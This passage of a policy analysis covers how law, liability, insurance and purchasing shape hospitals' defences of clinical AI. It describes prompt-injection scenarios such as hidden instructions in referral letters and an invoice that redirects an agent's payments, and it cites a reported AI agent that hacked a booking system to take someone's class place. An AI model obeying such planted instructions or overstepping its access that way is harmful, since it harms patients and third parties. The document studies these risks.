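The most detailed figures come from Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device manufacturers. It read more than 30 letters in which the FDA asked manufacturers for additional information. The company's *Press kit* (2026) reports that 90% of the letters raised problems with the list of software components. Manufacturers had usually included the list, but it lacked support dates or was not machine-readable. In 40% of the letters, reviewers complained about draft or blank documents, according to the company's full tally.

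These percentages describe a small set of submissions that had already run into trouble, so they don't show how common such problems are across all submissions. They also don't show whether submissions have improved since 2023 or how many months the letters added to a review.

Espinosa (2026), the company's founder, writes that most deficiencies concern documentation rather than insecure devices. The law may mostly produce paperwork, but some of it has practical value. For example, a hospital cannot plan to replace a device if it doesn't know when support will end.

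Other complaints in the letters were closer to actual security. Reviewers did not accept automated scans for known flaws in place of penetration tests. In 30% of the letters, they objected that the manufacturer had estimated how likely an attack was instead of how easily someone could exploit a flaw. They also questioned manufacturers that relied on screws, enclosures or trained staff to keep attackers out. A company that has to commission a penetration test will probably find some flaws it would otherwise have missed, so I suspect the law has made new devices somewhat safer.

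Recalls and vulnerability counts cannot show whether the law has made devices safer. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (2026) cites an FDA alert about a cybersecurity correction to the controller for Abiomed's Impella heart pump. Such a correction shows that the device had a problem, but also that somebody found it and acted. Because section 524B requires manufacturers to look for flaws and coordinate their disclosure, the number of known flaws could rise even as devices become safer.

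The vulnerability figures also lack a baseline. *Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China* repeats an estimate that 53% of connected devices contain critical vulnerabilities, but a single figure cannot show a trend. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a tool that collects medical device flaws from US government warnings. The tool found 18 flaws with publicly available exploits. That number is a better indication of danger than a raw count of flaws, but it doesn't separate devices by when the FDA reviewed them.

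Researchers could get closer to measuring the law's effect by buying successive models of the same device, some submitted shortly before October 2023 and some shortly after. Testers who did not know which were which could spend a fixed number of days attacking each one. The main difficulty is that newer models would probably have improved even without the law. Comparing them with similar products sold only in countries without such a law would help researchers account for this. Manufacturers also knew the deadline in advance, and those with the weakest security had the most reason to submit early.

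Even a well-designed study might find that the law had a modest effect, because FDA reviewers were already asking about security before 2023. The law gave them clearer authority and a way to refuse incomplete submissions, so comparing it with no regulation at all would exaggerate its effect.

### Legacy devices and the hospital's network

Section 524B applies when a manufacturer makes a submission, so it does not automatically cover devices that the FDA authorised earlier. Many of these are legacy devices, which are still in use but cannot reasonably be protected against current threats. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, an article for specialists who run heart-lung machines, notes that security varies widely between devices because it used to be voluntary.

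A manufacturer can also keep selling an older model that it has not changed enough to need a new submission. Suppose a hospital replaces a tenth of its devices each year, and the share of its purchases that have gone through the new process rises steadily from zero in October 2023 to 100% five years later. After three years, it will have replaced 30% of its devices, but only 9% of all its devices will have gone through the new process.

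An older device has to meet the new requirements if its manufacturer changes it enough to need a new submission. This could give manufacturers a reason to put off major upgrades. The FDA reduces this problem by asking for less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect security. It can also still act against a dangerous older device under its general authority over device safety.

Today's new devices will become legacy devices too. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell customers when support will end and have a process for transferring the risk to them. A hospital can then replace the device, disconnect it, or keep using it and accept the risk. Poor hospitals are more likely to keep using it, so the law will probably benefit them last.

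Section 524B also does not require hospitals to improve their networks, although the FDA recommends that manufacturers design devices for the least secure network they expect a customer to have. Attackers can also get in without touching a medical device. The attack in Vermont began with an email, so more secure infusion pumps would not have stopped it.

### Which clinical AI products the law covers

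A hospital's AI product can be a cyber device only if it is legally a medical device. Most AI products easily meet the other conditions, since they are software and usually run over the internet.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. These include software for running a healthcare facility, keeping patient records, or encouraging a healthy lifestyle without treating a disease.

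Congress also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) lists four criteria that such software must meet to be excluded. The first is that it does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. The other three are, roughly, that it displays medical information, makes recommendations to a health professional and lets that professional independently review the reasons for them.

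The table applies these rules to some typical hospital products. The less certain answers depend on what the vendor says the product is for.

| Product | Is it legally a device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for strokes on brain scans | Yes | It analyses medical images |
| Chatbot that discusses parking and visiting hours | No | It does administrative work |
| Assistant that reorders a waiting list | Probably not for routine bookings, but possibly if it judges how ill patients are | Its purpose may be administrative or clinical |
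| Tool that drafts a doctor's notes | Probably not, unless it also suggests a diagnosis or treatment | It keeps records |
| Chatbot that answers nurses' questions about medicines | Uncertain | The nurse must be able to review the basis for its advice |
| Chatbot that recommends treatment to patients | Probably | The exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals |

The exclusion for clinicians' software assumes that a professional can catch a bad recommendation by checking the reasons for it. Prompt injection weakens that assumption, because it can make an assistant leave something out and still give reasons that look sensible. The exclusion also gives vendors a reason to present a product as advice to a clinician, which avoids FDA review but leaves the hospital's staff to catch the errors.

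By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most in radiology, cardiology and neurology. According to the Congressional Research Service, none appeared to use generative AI. The FDA had given one patient-facing generative AI product, from RecovryAI, a "breakthrough" designation, which does not permit its sale. Section 524B has therefore done almost nothing so far to protect the language models that hospitals use.

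The Congressional Research Service also notes that the FDA had been considering exempting several types of AI radiology software from the submission usually required before sale. If it did, the FDA would have no submission to refuse for those products.

### Whether a submission has to deal with jailbreaks

Section 524B refers to "vulnerabilities and exploits" without naming any type of attack, so the FDA can probably ask about jailbreaks and prompt injection when a chatbot counts as a medical device. The 2026 guidance also recommends testing devices with deliberate misuse and unexpected inputs, which could include malicious prompts.

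The FDA's most specific document on AI is a draft from January 2025. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the AI risks the FDA wants manufacturers of cyber devices to address: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. The list does not include prompt injection or jailbreaks.

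Model evasion is the closest equivalent to a jailbreak. It uses inputs designed to make a model give the wrong answer, such as a subtly altered scan on which the software misses a tumour. But a manufacturer could test an image classifier thoroughly for evasion without learning anything about how to defend a chatbot.

The FDA may already ask for more than its draft guidance lists. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about AI devices, with examples concerning training data and access to personal information. Blue Goat Cyber tells manufacturers that the FDA now expects them to address prompt injection too, although it notes that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Blue Goat Cyber sells help with submissions, so it benefits if manufacturers believe the requirements are growing.

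Adding jailbreaks to the list would not be enough, because the law was written for products that their manufacturers can repair. A vendor that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model would have to patch critical flaws that it could not fully fix. Such a rule binds the vendor but not the model's developer, and Laufer and colleagues found that weak standards can backfire under that arrangement.

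A hospital would also learn less from the list of components than it does for ordinary software. The list could name the model and its version, but there is no public database where the hospital could look up that model's known jailbreaks. The model's developer may also update it after the vendor has finished testing. The FDA usually evaluates a device at one point in time, though it can approve a plan for certain later changes in advance. For a chatbot, such a plan would need to include new attacks by skilled testers after each change of model.

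The rules may soon become clearer. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for views on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. By November it had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### Rules for hospitals themselves

A law aimed at hospitals could cover the old devices, networks and administrative software that section 524B leaves out. The main federal one, the Security Rule under HIPAA (the US health privacy law), requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect electronic patient data.

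In January 2025, the health department proposed a much more detailed version of the HIPAA Security Rule. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, hospitals would have to keep an inventory of their systems, map their networks, encrypt more data and require a second proof of identity at login. They would also have to test for vulnerabilities, supervise their contractors more closely and plan how to recover from an attack.

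The proposal has not become law, so the existing rule still applies. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has moved the expected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and now classes the rule as a "long-term action". Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* says that the department received nearly 5,000 comments.

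Cost is one of the main objections. The department estimated in its proposal that the changes would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, across all the organisations covered. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, expects the changes to be slow and expensive to implement.

The EHR Association, which represents health records companies, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposed HIPAA security rule would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without saying which standards those are. Flexible wording lets a rule keep up with new threats, but a hospital may not know it has failed to comply until an investigator tells it so.

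The objection on cost has some merit. At attack rates from 2016 to 2021, the average hospital's expected loss from ransomware was roughly $30,000 to $50,000 a year, including the value of patients' lives. Preventing ransomware at those rates could not justify a rule that cost the hospital $200,000 a year. The rule could still be worthwhile if it also prevented many other breaches, or if attacks have since become several times more common or more damaging.

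New York already has its own cybersecurity regulation for general hospitals, adopted in October 2024. The requirement to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours took effect immediately. Hospitals had a year to meet the other requirements, which include a security programme, a chief information security officer, regular risk assessments and a second proof of identity for access from outside the hospital's network. The full regulation has applied only since October 2025, which is too recent to show much about its effect on attacks.

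Regulators have less power over an existing hospital than over a new device. The FDA can keep an insecure pump off the market while hospitals use another one, but closing a hospital because of its login system would probably harm more patients than it protected, so the regulator has to rely on inspections and penalties. Hospitals may then buy what the rule requires and make little use of it, as Angst and colleagues suspected some already do.

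Most of these requirements would not stop someone from manipulating a hospital's AI. Multi-factor authentication does not prevent a visitor from attacking a public chatbot, and encryption does not remove a hidden instruction from a referral letter. An inventory might help more, because a hospital that has to list its systems may discover a note-taking app that a doctor started using without approval.

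## How liability, insurance and purchasing affect spending

Unlike a mandate, liability lets a company choose its own security measures, but makes it pay if those choices harm somebody. Insurers can add pressure by charging a careless company more or refusing to cover it, and large customers can refuse to buy from it. Liability, insurance and purchasing could all apply to the chatbots and administrative software that medical device law leaves out.

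### Moving the loss onto the hospital

In the earlier worked example, a hospital expects attacks on its AI assistant to cost it $1 million and outsiders $3 million. It spends about $216,000 on security, while the social optimum is about $532,000. If the law made the hospital pay half of the outsiders' loss, its expected loss would rise to $2.5 million and, by the same formula, its best spending would rise to $400,000.

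That spending is still well below the social optimum, but it achieves most of the benefit because the most useful measures come first. The combined cost of security and attacks falls from $1.48 million to $1.20 million, compared with $1.16 million at the optimum.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the hospital pays however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the courts treated $532,000 of security as reasonable. A hospital that met this standard would face costs of about $691,000, including its own remaining losses. A hospital that fell short and had to pay half of the outside loss would face at least $900,000, so it would do better to comply. A standard this clear would still make compliance the better choice if careless hospitals paid only about a fifth of the outside loss. Courts have no such formula, and a hospital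 that cannot predict what they will require may spend too little or too much.

### From a harmed patient to a paid claim

The hospital bears an outside loss only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the attack and brings a claim, and the hospital can pay. If each of these happened half the time, independently, the hospital would bear only a sixteenth of the outside loss. Under strict liability, it would then do best to spend about $245,000. Under a negligence rule, it would save money by ignoring the standard. For the hospital to bear half the loss, each step would have to happen 84% of the time.

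For AI, the weakest step is probably noticing what caused the harm. A patient who has an allergic reaction knows about the reaction, but not that a manipulated summary left out the allergy. Similarly, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

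Harm is hard to trace to an attack, even one that everyone knows about. In July 2019, a baby was born at Springhill Medical Center in Alabama during a ransomware attack, suffered brain damage and died nine months later. The mother sued, alleging that the attack had cut off the display of fetal heart readings at the nurses' station. The hospital denied wrongdoing. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the obstetrician had texted a colleague that she would have delivered the baby by caesarean if she had seen the readings. Few patients will have such direct evidence linking an attack to their harm.

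Courts can sometimes reach a decision without such evidence. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose might be similar. Fault is harder to infer when an AI summary omits an allergy, because doctors also overlook allergies without AI.

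The attacker's involvement complicates the claim further. US courts tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, and some have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect many courts to hear misuse cases against AI developers, because so many experts have warned about the misuse of AI. Prompt injection is about as well known, so a hospital would have trouble calling it unforeseeable. A patient who jailbreaks a chatbot and then follows its advice has a much weaker case, because the patient caused the failure.

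Many claims are also too small to be worth a lawyer's time. Axios describes an Australian whose AI agent allegedly hacked a booking system and removed someone from a full fitness class to give its user the place. If an attack delayed 10,000 patients by an hour each, the total harm would be large, but no patient would have much reason to sue alone. Larger claims can take years, and most viable ones settle, so judges get few chances to say what reasonable care requires. The prospect of a long case can still make a company more careful.

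A hospital that could pay at most $10 million has the same financial reason to prevent a $50 million disaster as a $10 million one. This matters most for small rural hospitals. The attacker may owe the patient more than anyone else does, but is usually hard to find.

### When the AI firm and its user share the work

If the claim does succeed, whether the hospital or the AI firm pays affects how hard each works to prevent the next failure. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study this choice for accidental errors.

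In the model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is worth V to the expert, but with probability q conditions are bad and it also does harm H to a patient and damage d to the expert's reputation. An AI system recommends one of the options. With probability ρ its information is sound and its recommendation is correct; otherwise the recommendation is equally likely to be either option. The AI firm can invest to raise ρ above a publicly known baseline, but the expert cannot see whether it has. The expert can pay k to check a recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with probability m.

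If the expert is liable, the expert bears all the consequences and so checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the AI firm invests nothing in improving its AI, because it does not bear the harm and customers will not pay for an improvement they cannot see.

If the AI firm is liable, it invests in reliability until the cost of a further unit equals qH/2. If the expert checks, this falls to (1 − m)qH/2, where m is the share of hallucinations that the checks catch, because the firm doesn't have to pay for errors that are caught. If checks catch 80% of hallucinations, the firm's incentive to invest falls by 80%. The expert also has less reason to check.

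The table applies the paper's illustrative values (V = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, d = 4, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2) and its cost function to two AI systems. Combined profit also measures social welfare here, because the liable party compensates patients in full.

| Accuracy before investment | Who is liable | Accuracy after investment | Does the expert check? | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Expert | 75% | Yes | 1.12 |
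| 75% | AI firm | 82% | No | 0.99 |
| 90% | Expert | 90% | Yes | 2.04 |
| 90% | AI firm | 95% | No | 2.19 |

De Chiara and colleagues prove that making the AI firm liable is always better once starting accuracy is high enough. The threshold is about 83% here, though it depends on the numbers used. Below it, the checking that would be lost under firm liability is worth more than the firm's investment.

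Experts with more reputation at stake may check the AI's work too much when the AI firm is liable. They may instead avoid the AI altogether because they expect not to check its work and fear embarrassment if it is wrong.

Sharing liability gives the AI firm some incentive to invest and the expert some incentive to check. Giving the expert a larger share improves checking but reduces the firm's investment, so the best split depends on which matters more. Alternatively, the firm could be liable only if the expert has checked. The expert then checks more than is useful, sometimes only to shift liability to the firm. A court would also need proof of the check, which a hospital might supply by having doctors click a box marked "reviewed".

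Much of this depends on the expert being unable to see how accurate the AI is. If the expert could see that, the firm could charge more for a better system, and making the expert solely liable would lead both sides to put in the right amount of effort. Better public tests of accuracy therefore strengthen the case for putting liability on deployers.

### From errors to attacks

Buyers find it at least as hard to judge an AI system's robustness to attack as its accuracy, because they learn even less about robustness from daily use.

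The model's estimate of the value of checking applies less well to attacks. In the model, hallucinations occur at random and are caught at random, but an attacker can choose errors that look normal. With the values in the table, checking is not worthwhile at any level of accuracy if it catches fewer than about 11% of errors. In that case, making a doctor liable for such attacks would shift the cost without preventing much of the harm.

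An attacker can also choose the direction of the error. An AI that does no better than a coin flip still recommends the safe option half the time, but an attacker who wants to hurt patients can make it recommend the dangerous one every time. This doubles the average harm from each failure under bad conditions and makes a robust model more valuable.

The expert in the model cannot contain an attack. A real hospital can limit the damage by removing the assistant's access to the waiting list, even if nobody could have recognised the attack. Some liability for the hospital therefore remains useful however good attackers become at avoiding human checks. Developers also need some liability, because only they can fix the underlying AI model.

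### Negligence and false claims in the United States

US law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. Courts treat a breach of a safety law, or a failure to follow industry standards, as strong evidence of negligence. Following the rules does not guarantee protection from liability, so liability can push a company to do more than a regulator requires. But few standards for defending AI exist yet, and the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful.

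Early claims against deployers have concerned ordinary errors rather than attacks. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal found the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the US, patients have sued health insurers, alleging that AI wrongly denied them care that their doctors had recommended. These cases suggest that a deployer cannot simply blame its software, but they do not settle how much it must do to keep attackers out.

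The False Claims Act avoids several of the problems with patients' lawsuits. It lets the US government recover money from companies that make false claims for payment, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share. Morgan Lewis describes a case against Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines. A whistleblower alleged that the company had ignored security flaws in its products and that this had led to misrepresentations under federal grants and contracts. Illumina settled in 2025 for $9.8 million. The government did not need to show that anyone had attacked a machine or harmed a patient.

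The case relied on the FDA's older quality rules, not section 524B, but under the newer law manufacturers make more specific security promises, which they could break. An AI vendor could face a similar claim if it falsely told a federal hospital that it had tested its product against prompt injection. Because this approach punishes the false statement, a vendor can avoid the risk by promising less, unless the government requires the promise.

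### What European law requires

The European Union has changed its liability rules and its product rules. In EU law, the "provider" of an AI system is roughly the company that puts it on the market under its own name. For a hospital's AI assistant, that is usually the vendor.

| Rule | Who has the main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | Providers, and deployers who make them on purpose | 2 December 2026 |
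| New Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software vendors | Member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emergency triage | Providers, with lighter duties for deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | Providers, with lighter duties for deployers | 2 August 2028 |

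The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), imposes liability without fault. It covers cloud software and treats AI providers as manufacturers, according to the text published by Lexaris. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But according to the European Parliament's summary, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

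Under the directive, weak cybersecurity or a failure to provide security updates can make a product defective, according to the law firm Reed Smith. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. Manufacturers can sometimes escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time of sale, but they lose this defence if the defect came from software or a missing safety update within their control (Product Law Perspective, 2026). A vendor therefore could not easily avoid liability for an old chatbot by arguing that a jailbreak was new.

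Vendors cannot use their contracts to avoid a patient's claim, though businesses can agree among themselves who ultimately pays. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that, under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. A hospital that only uses a vendor's product is not its manufacturer, so a patient suing the hospital must usually rely on national negligence or contract law.

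The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some of those claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt. Its *Article 15*, published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Somebody who hides an instruction in a referral letter seems to be an unauthorised third party, but it is less clear whether a patient who jailbreaks a chatbot through a legitimate account is one. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity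 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. compare these provisions with machine learning research and also find shortcomings.

Deployers have lighter duties than providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital using an AI system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. If the hospital has reason to think using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The article does not require the hospital to test the system against attack, though the logs could help a patient or an investigator find out what happened in an incident.

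None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the duties for listed uses, which were due in August 2026, and those for regulated products, due in August 2027, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared. Systems already on sale when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. As with medical devices, this leaves older products in use and could make a vendor reluctant to redesign a weak one.

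The Omnibus deals with jailbreaks most directly in its ban on AI-generated intimate images. A provider breaks the law if its system can foreseeably produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, and the provider must take into account that users will try to get around those safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system to produce such images. The duty to resist jailbreaks therefore falls on the provider, which can do the most about them, but only for this one kind of output.

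### What insurers reward

Insurance can undo the effect of liability. Suppose the hospital with $2.5 million of expected losses buys a policy that covers 80% of them, at a premium that doesn't depend on its security. It then bears only $500,000 of the expected losses, and the best amount for it to spend on security falls from $400,000 to about $124,000. If the insurer instead cuts the premium by as much as expected claims fall, the hospital will still want to spend $400,000.

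Insurers find it difficult to base premiums on a customer's security because they cannot easily observe it. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined documents that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Premiums depended heavily on a company's size and industry, and only some insurers adjusted them for security. This evidence predates the rise in ransomware claims that made many insurers stricter, so it probably understates how much security matters to them now.

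Insurers can also make security measures, such as backups or a second proof of identity at login, a condition of cover, and they sometimes enforce these conditions. In 2015, Columbia Casualty sued to recover a $4.1 million data breach settlement from Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, alleging that the group had not maintained the security described in its application. The court dismissed the case because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy over false statements about login security, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. A hospital that fills in its application carelessly could therefore end up without cover.

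These conditions concern ordinary IT security, which does little to stop people from manipulating an AI assistant. The hospital's policy might also not cover such an attack. Coverage under cyber policies often depends on unauthorised access to a computer system, and a visitor who manipulates a chatbot through its text box may not have gained such access.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. If a hospital's policy contains such an exclusion, the hospital bears the risk itself, which gives it more reason to defend its AI. But if a large claim then bankrupts the hospital, its patients may go uncompensated.

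Specialist insurers have taken the opposite approach. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a security standard that includes regular adversarial testing. This could give vendors a direct financial reason to test their products. However, insurers usually base prices on years of past claims, and there have been few claims over attacks on AI. Until there are more, a discount for passing such a test will mostly reflect the insurer's judgement about the test.

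### What large buyers can demand

A hospital can require security as a condition of purchase without waiting for a court or an insurer to act. Large hospital groups are most likely to succeed, because a vendor will do more to keep a customer with 50 hospitals than a customer with one. Small hospitals also benefit if the vendor sells the same improved product to everyone.

Organisations can also buy together. Suppose an independent test of a chatbot costs $100,000 and would save each hospital that uses it $30,000 in expected losses. No hospital would pay for the test alone, but it would be worthwhile for four sharing the cost. US hospitals already use group purchasing organisations to negotiate prices for supplies, and these could negotiate security terms as well.

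Hospitals buying medical devices can copy terms from *Model Contract-Language for Medtech Cybersecurity*, published in 2022 by the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a group of US hospitals, manufacturers and other health organisations. For AI, public buyers in Europe can use model clauses that the European Commission helped to develop and that experts updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires suppliers to provide "appropriate" robustness and cybersecurity, in terms close to those of the AI Act. The buyer and supplier still have to settle how much testing is enough.

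European law will also affect contracts further up the supply chain. Under the Omnibus, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. If a hospital turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid this by clearly stating that customers may not use its system for high-risk purposes. Some vendors of general chatbots will probably say this, which would leave the hospital with less help.

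Accreditation could raise standards at hospitals that negotiate badly. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance recommends governance, local monitoring, protection of patient data and confidential reporting of safety incidents. But it is voluntary, and a hospital could follow it without testing how well its AI withstands attack.

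A useful purchasing clause would be more specific. It could require testers independent of the vendor to attack the product for a stated number of days, including through documents the AI reads, and to repeat the tests after each model change. The hospital would need to see the results and have the right to switch off the affected features until the vendor fixed a serious flaw. Hospitals seldom publish their contracts, so it is hard to know how many include terms like these.

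### Paperwork and delay

Critics argue that liability and regulation mainly produce paperwork and hold back useful products. Stanciuc reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, said in the October debate that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that even the existing Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus mostly bought time without fixing this. According to the Omnibus, compliance has been a heavier burden than expected.

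When nobody can measure how well defences work, there is a serious risk that organisations will produce paperwork instead of improving them. A hospital worried about lawsuits may prefer a file of policies to an adversarial test, because a bad test result could be used against it in court. Courts could reduce this problem by giving hospitals credit for acting on test findings. Buyers could also reduce it by asking suppliers what happened when their systems were attacked, instead of whether they have a policy.

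Delaying deployment can easily cost more than it saves. In the worked example, making the hospital pay half of the outside loss reduces combined costs by about $281,000. If that is the annual saving and the assistant produces $1 million of benefits a year, a 15-week delay would cancel out the first year's saving. The trade-off is worse for a low-risk system, such as a chatbot that discusses parking, and it would make little sense to delay one until it could resist expert attackers.

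Medical implants provide the best evidence that liability can discourage innovation further along a supply chain. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a sudden, large increase in the risk of lawsuits for suppliers of the plastics used in implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' innovation in plastics did not fall significantly. Implants were a small market for these suppliers, so they could avoid the risk by no longer selling to implant makers.

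An AI developer could do the same to hospitals by forbidding medical uses of its model. Congress responded to the implant problem in 1998 by protecting suppliers of raw materials from many lawsuits. Similar protection for AI developers would help keep their models available to hospitals. But a developer can fix a jailbreak for every hospital at once, whereas a supplier of plastic usually cannot make the finished implant safe.

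## A forecast of how deployers will handle jailbreak risk

One way to forecast how hospitals will defend their AI is to assume that events will follow a similar past case, unless there is good reason to think otherwise. The obvious case is hospital cybersecurity. Taken at face value, it suggests that most hospitals will spend little until an attack hurts them, that rules will reach manufacturers before hospitals, and that both changes will be slow. The FDA began refusing inadequate submissions nine years after its first final guidance on device security. At that pace, a process that began with the draft AI guidance of January 2025 would lead to refusals in about 2034.

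### Whether hospital cybersecurity is a fair comparison

A past case is a good guide to a new one only if both share the features that caused the past outcome. The last column of the table shows whether each feature gives a hospital more or less reason to spend on defending its AI than on stopping ransomware.

| Feature | Ransomware | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Reason to spend on AI defence |
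|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | The hospital and outsiders, roughly half each | Often only the user who attempts a jailbreak; often a patient or clinician in a prompt injection | Weaker |
| How visible attacks are | Computers stop working | The hospital may never notice | Weaker |
| How fast defences age | A patch usually fixes a flaw for good, but old equipment stays in use for years | Blocking one jailbreak leaves others, but developers replace hosted models often | Unclear |
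| Who can fix the flaw | Often the hospital's own IT staff | Mainly the model developer | Weaker |
| What the attacker earns | A ransom | Usually nothing from a chatbot, possibly a lot from an agent | Weaker for chatbots |

Most of these differences suggest that hospitals will spend even less on defending AI than they did on defending against ransomware. They also suggest that low spending will often do less damage than it did with ransomware.

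The most important difference is that the model's developer can fix the flaw, whereas a hospital may have to update thousands of machines itself to fix an ordinary software flaw. When the developer improves a model that runs on its own computers, a rural hospital with one IT employee can benefit as soon as the largest hospital group does, usually at no extra cost. A hospital's safety therefore depends much less on its own budget than it did with ransomware. The main delay comes from the vendor, which may keep its product on an older model until it has tested the new one.

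Jailbreaks also differ from ransomware and prompt injection in who is harmed. When a jailbreak harms only the user who attempted it, an economist would not count the harm as an external cost, and a hospital has little reason to spend much preventing it. Patients whose operations are cancelled because of ransomware, and victims of prompt injection, did not choose the risk.

Finally, unlike ransomware, most jailbreaks aren't done for profit, but agents could change that. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a criminal hides an instruction in an invoice telling it to send the money to a different account. If an attempt costs $1, works one time in 50 and brings in $20,000 when it works, each attempt brings in $400 on average. If the hospital's staff check every new bank account and catch 95% of the frauds, the average falls to $20, which is still 20 times the cost of an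 attempt. The check prevents most of the hospital's losses but doesn't stop the attempts. To make them unprofitable, the hospital would have to cut the success rate below one in 20,000.

Hospitals' record on cybersecurity is a fair guide to how they will handle jailbreak risk, because the same managers will set the budgets, with the same staff shortages and dependence on vendors. That record is not much use for predicting how much harm will follow, since the harm depends mostly on what the models can do and what hospitals connect them to.

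### Why card companies acted sooner

Payment cards are a useful check on this forecast, because US banks and shops paid for better card security without waiting for a law. American cards used to store their details on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could easily copy. Chips are much harder to copy, but banks had to issue new cards and shops had to buy new terminals. Neither gained much unless the other also switched.

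The card networks solved this with a rule about who pays for fraud. The Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015) explains that from 1 October 2015, liability for fraudulent purchases would shift to whichever party, the card issuer or the retailer, still relied on the magnetic stripe. Both were already spending millions before the deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016), liability stayed where it was if both or neither had switched to chips. Issuers had historically paid about 60% of fraud losses and retailers 40%, and issuers bore most of the cost of fake cards used in shops.

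To illustrate how strong this incentive could be, suppose a shop takes $3,000 a year in payments from counterfeit cards and bears $300 of the loss. A $2,000 chip terminal that stopped all of this fraud would take almost seven years to pay for itself. Once the shop bears the whole $3,000, the terminal pays for itself in eight months.

Cash machines are an older example of the same effect. US banks had to cover fraudulent withdrawals, while British banks could often make their customers pay. Banks in both countries used similar technology, but fraud losses per person were higher in Britain.

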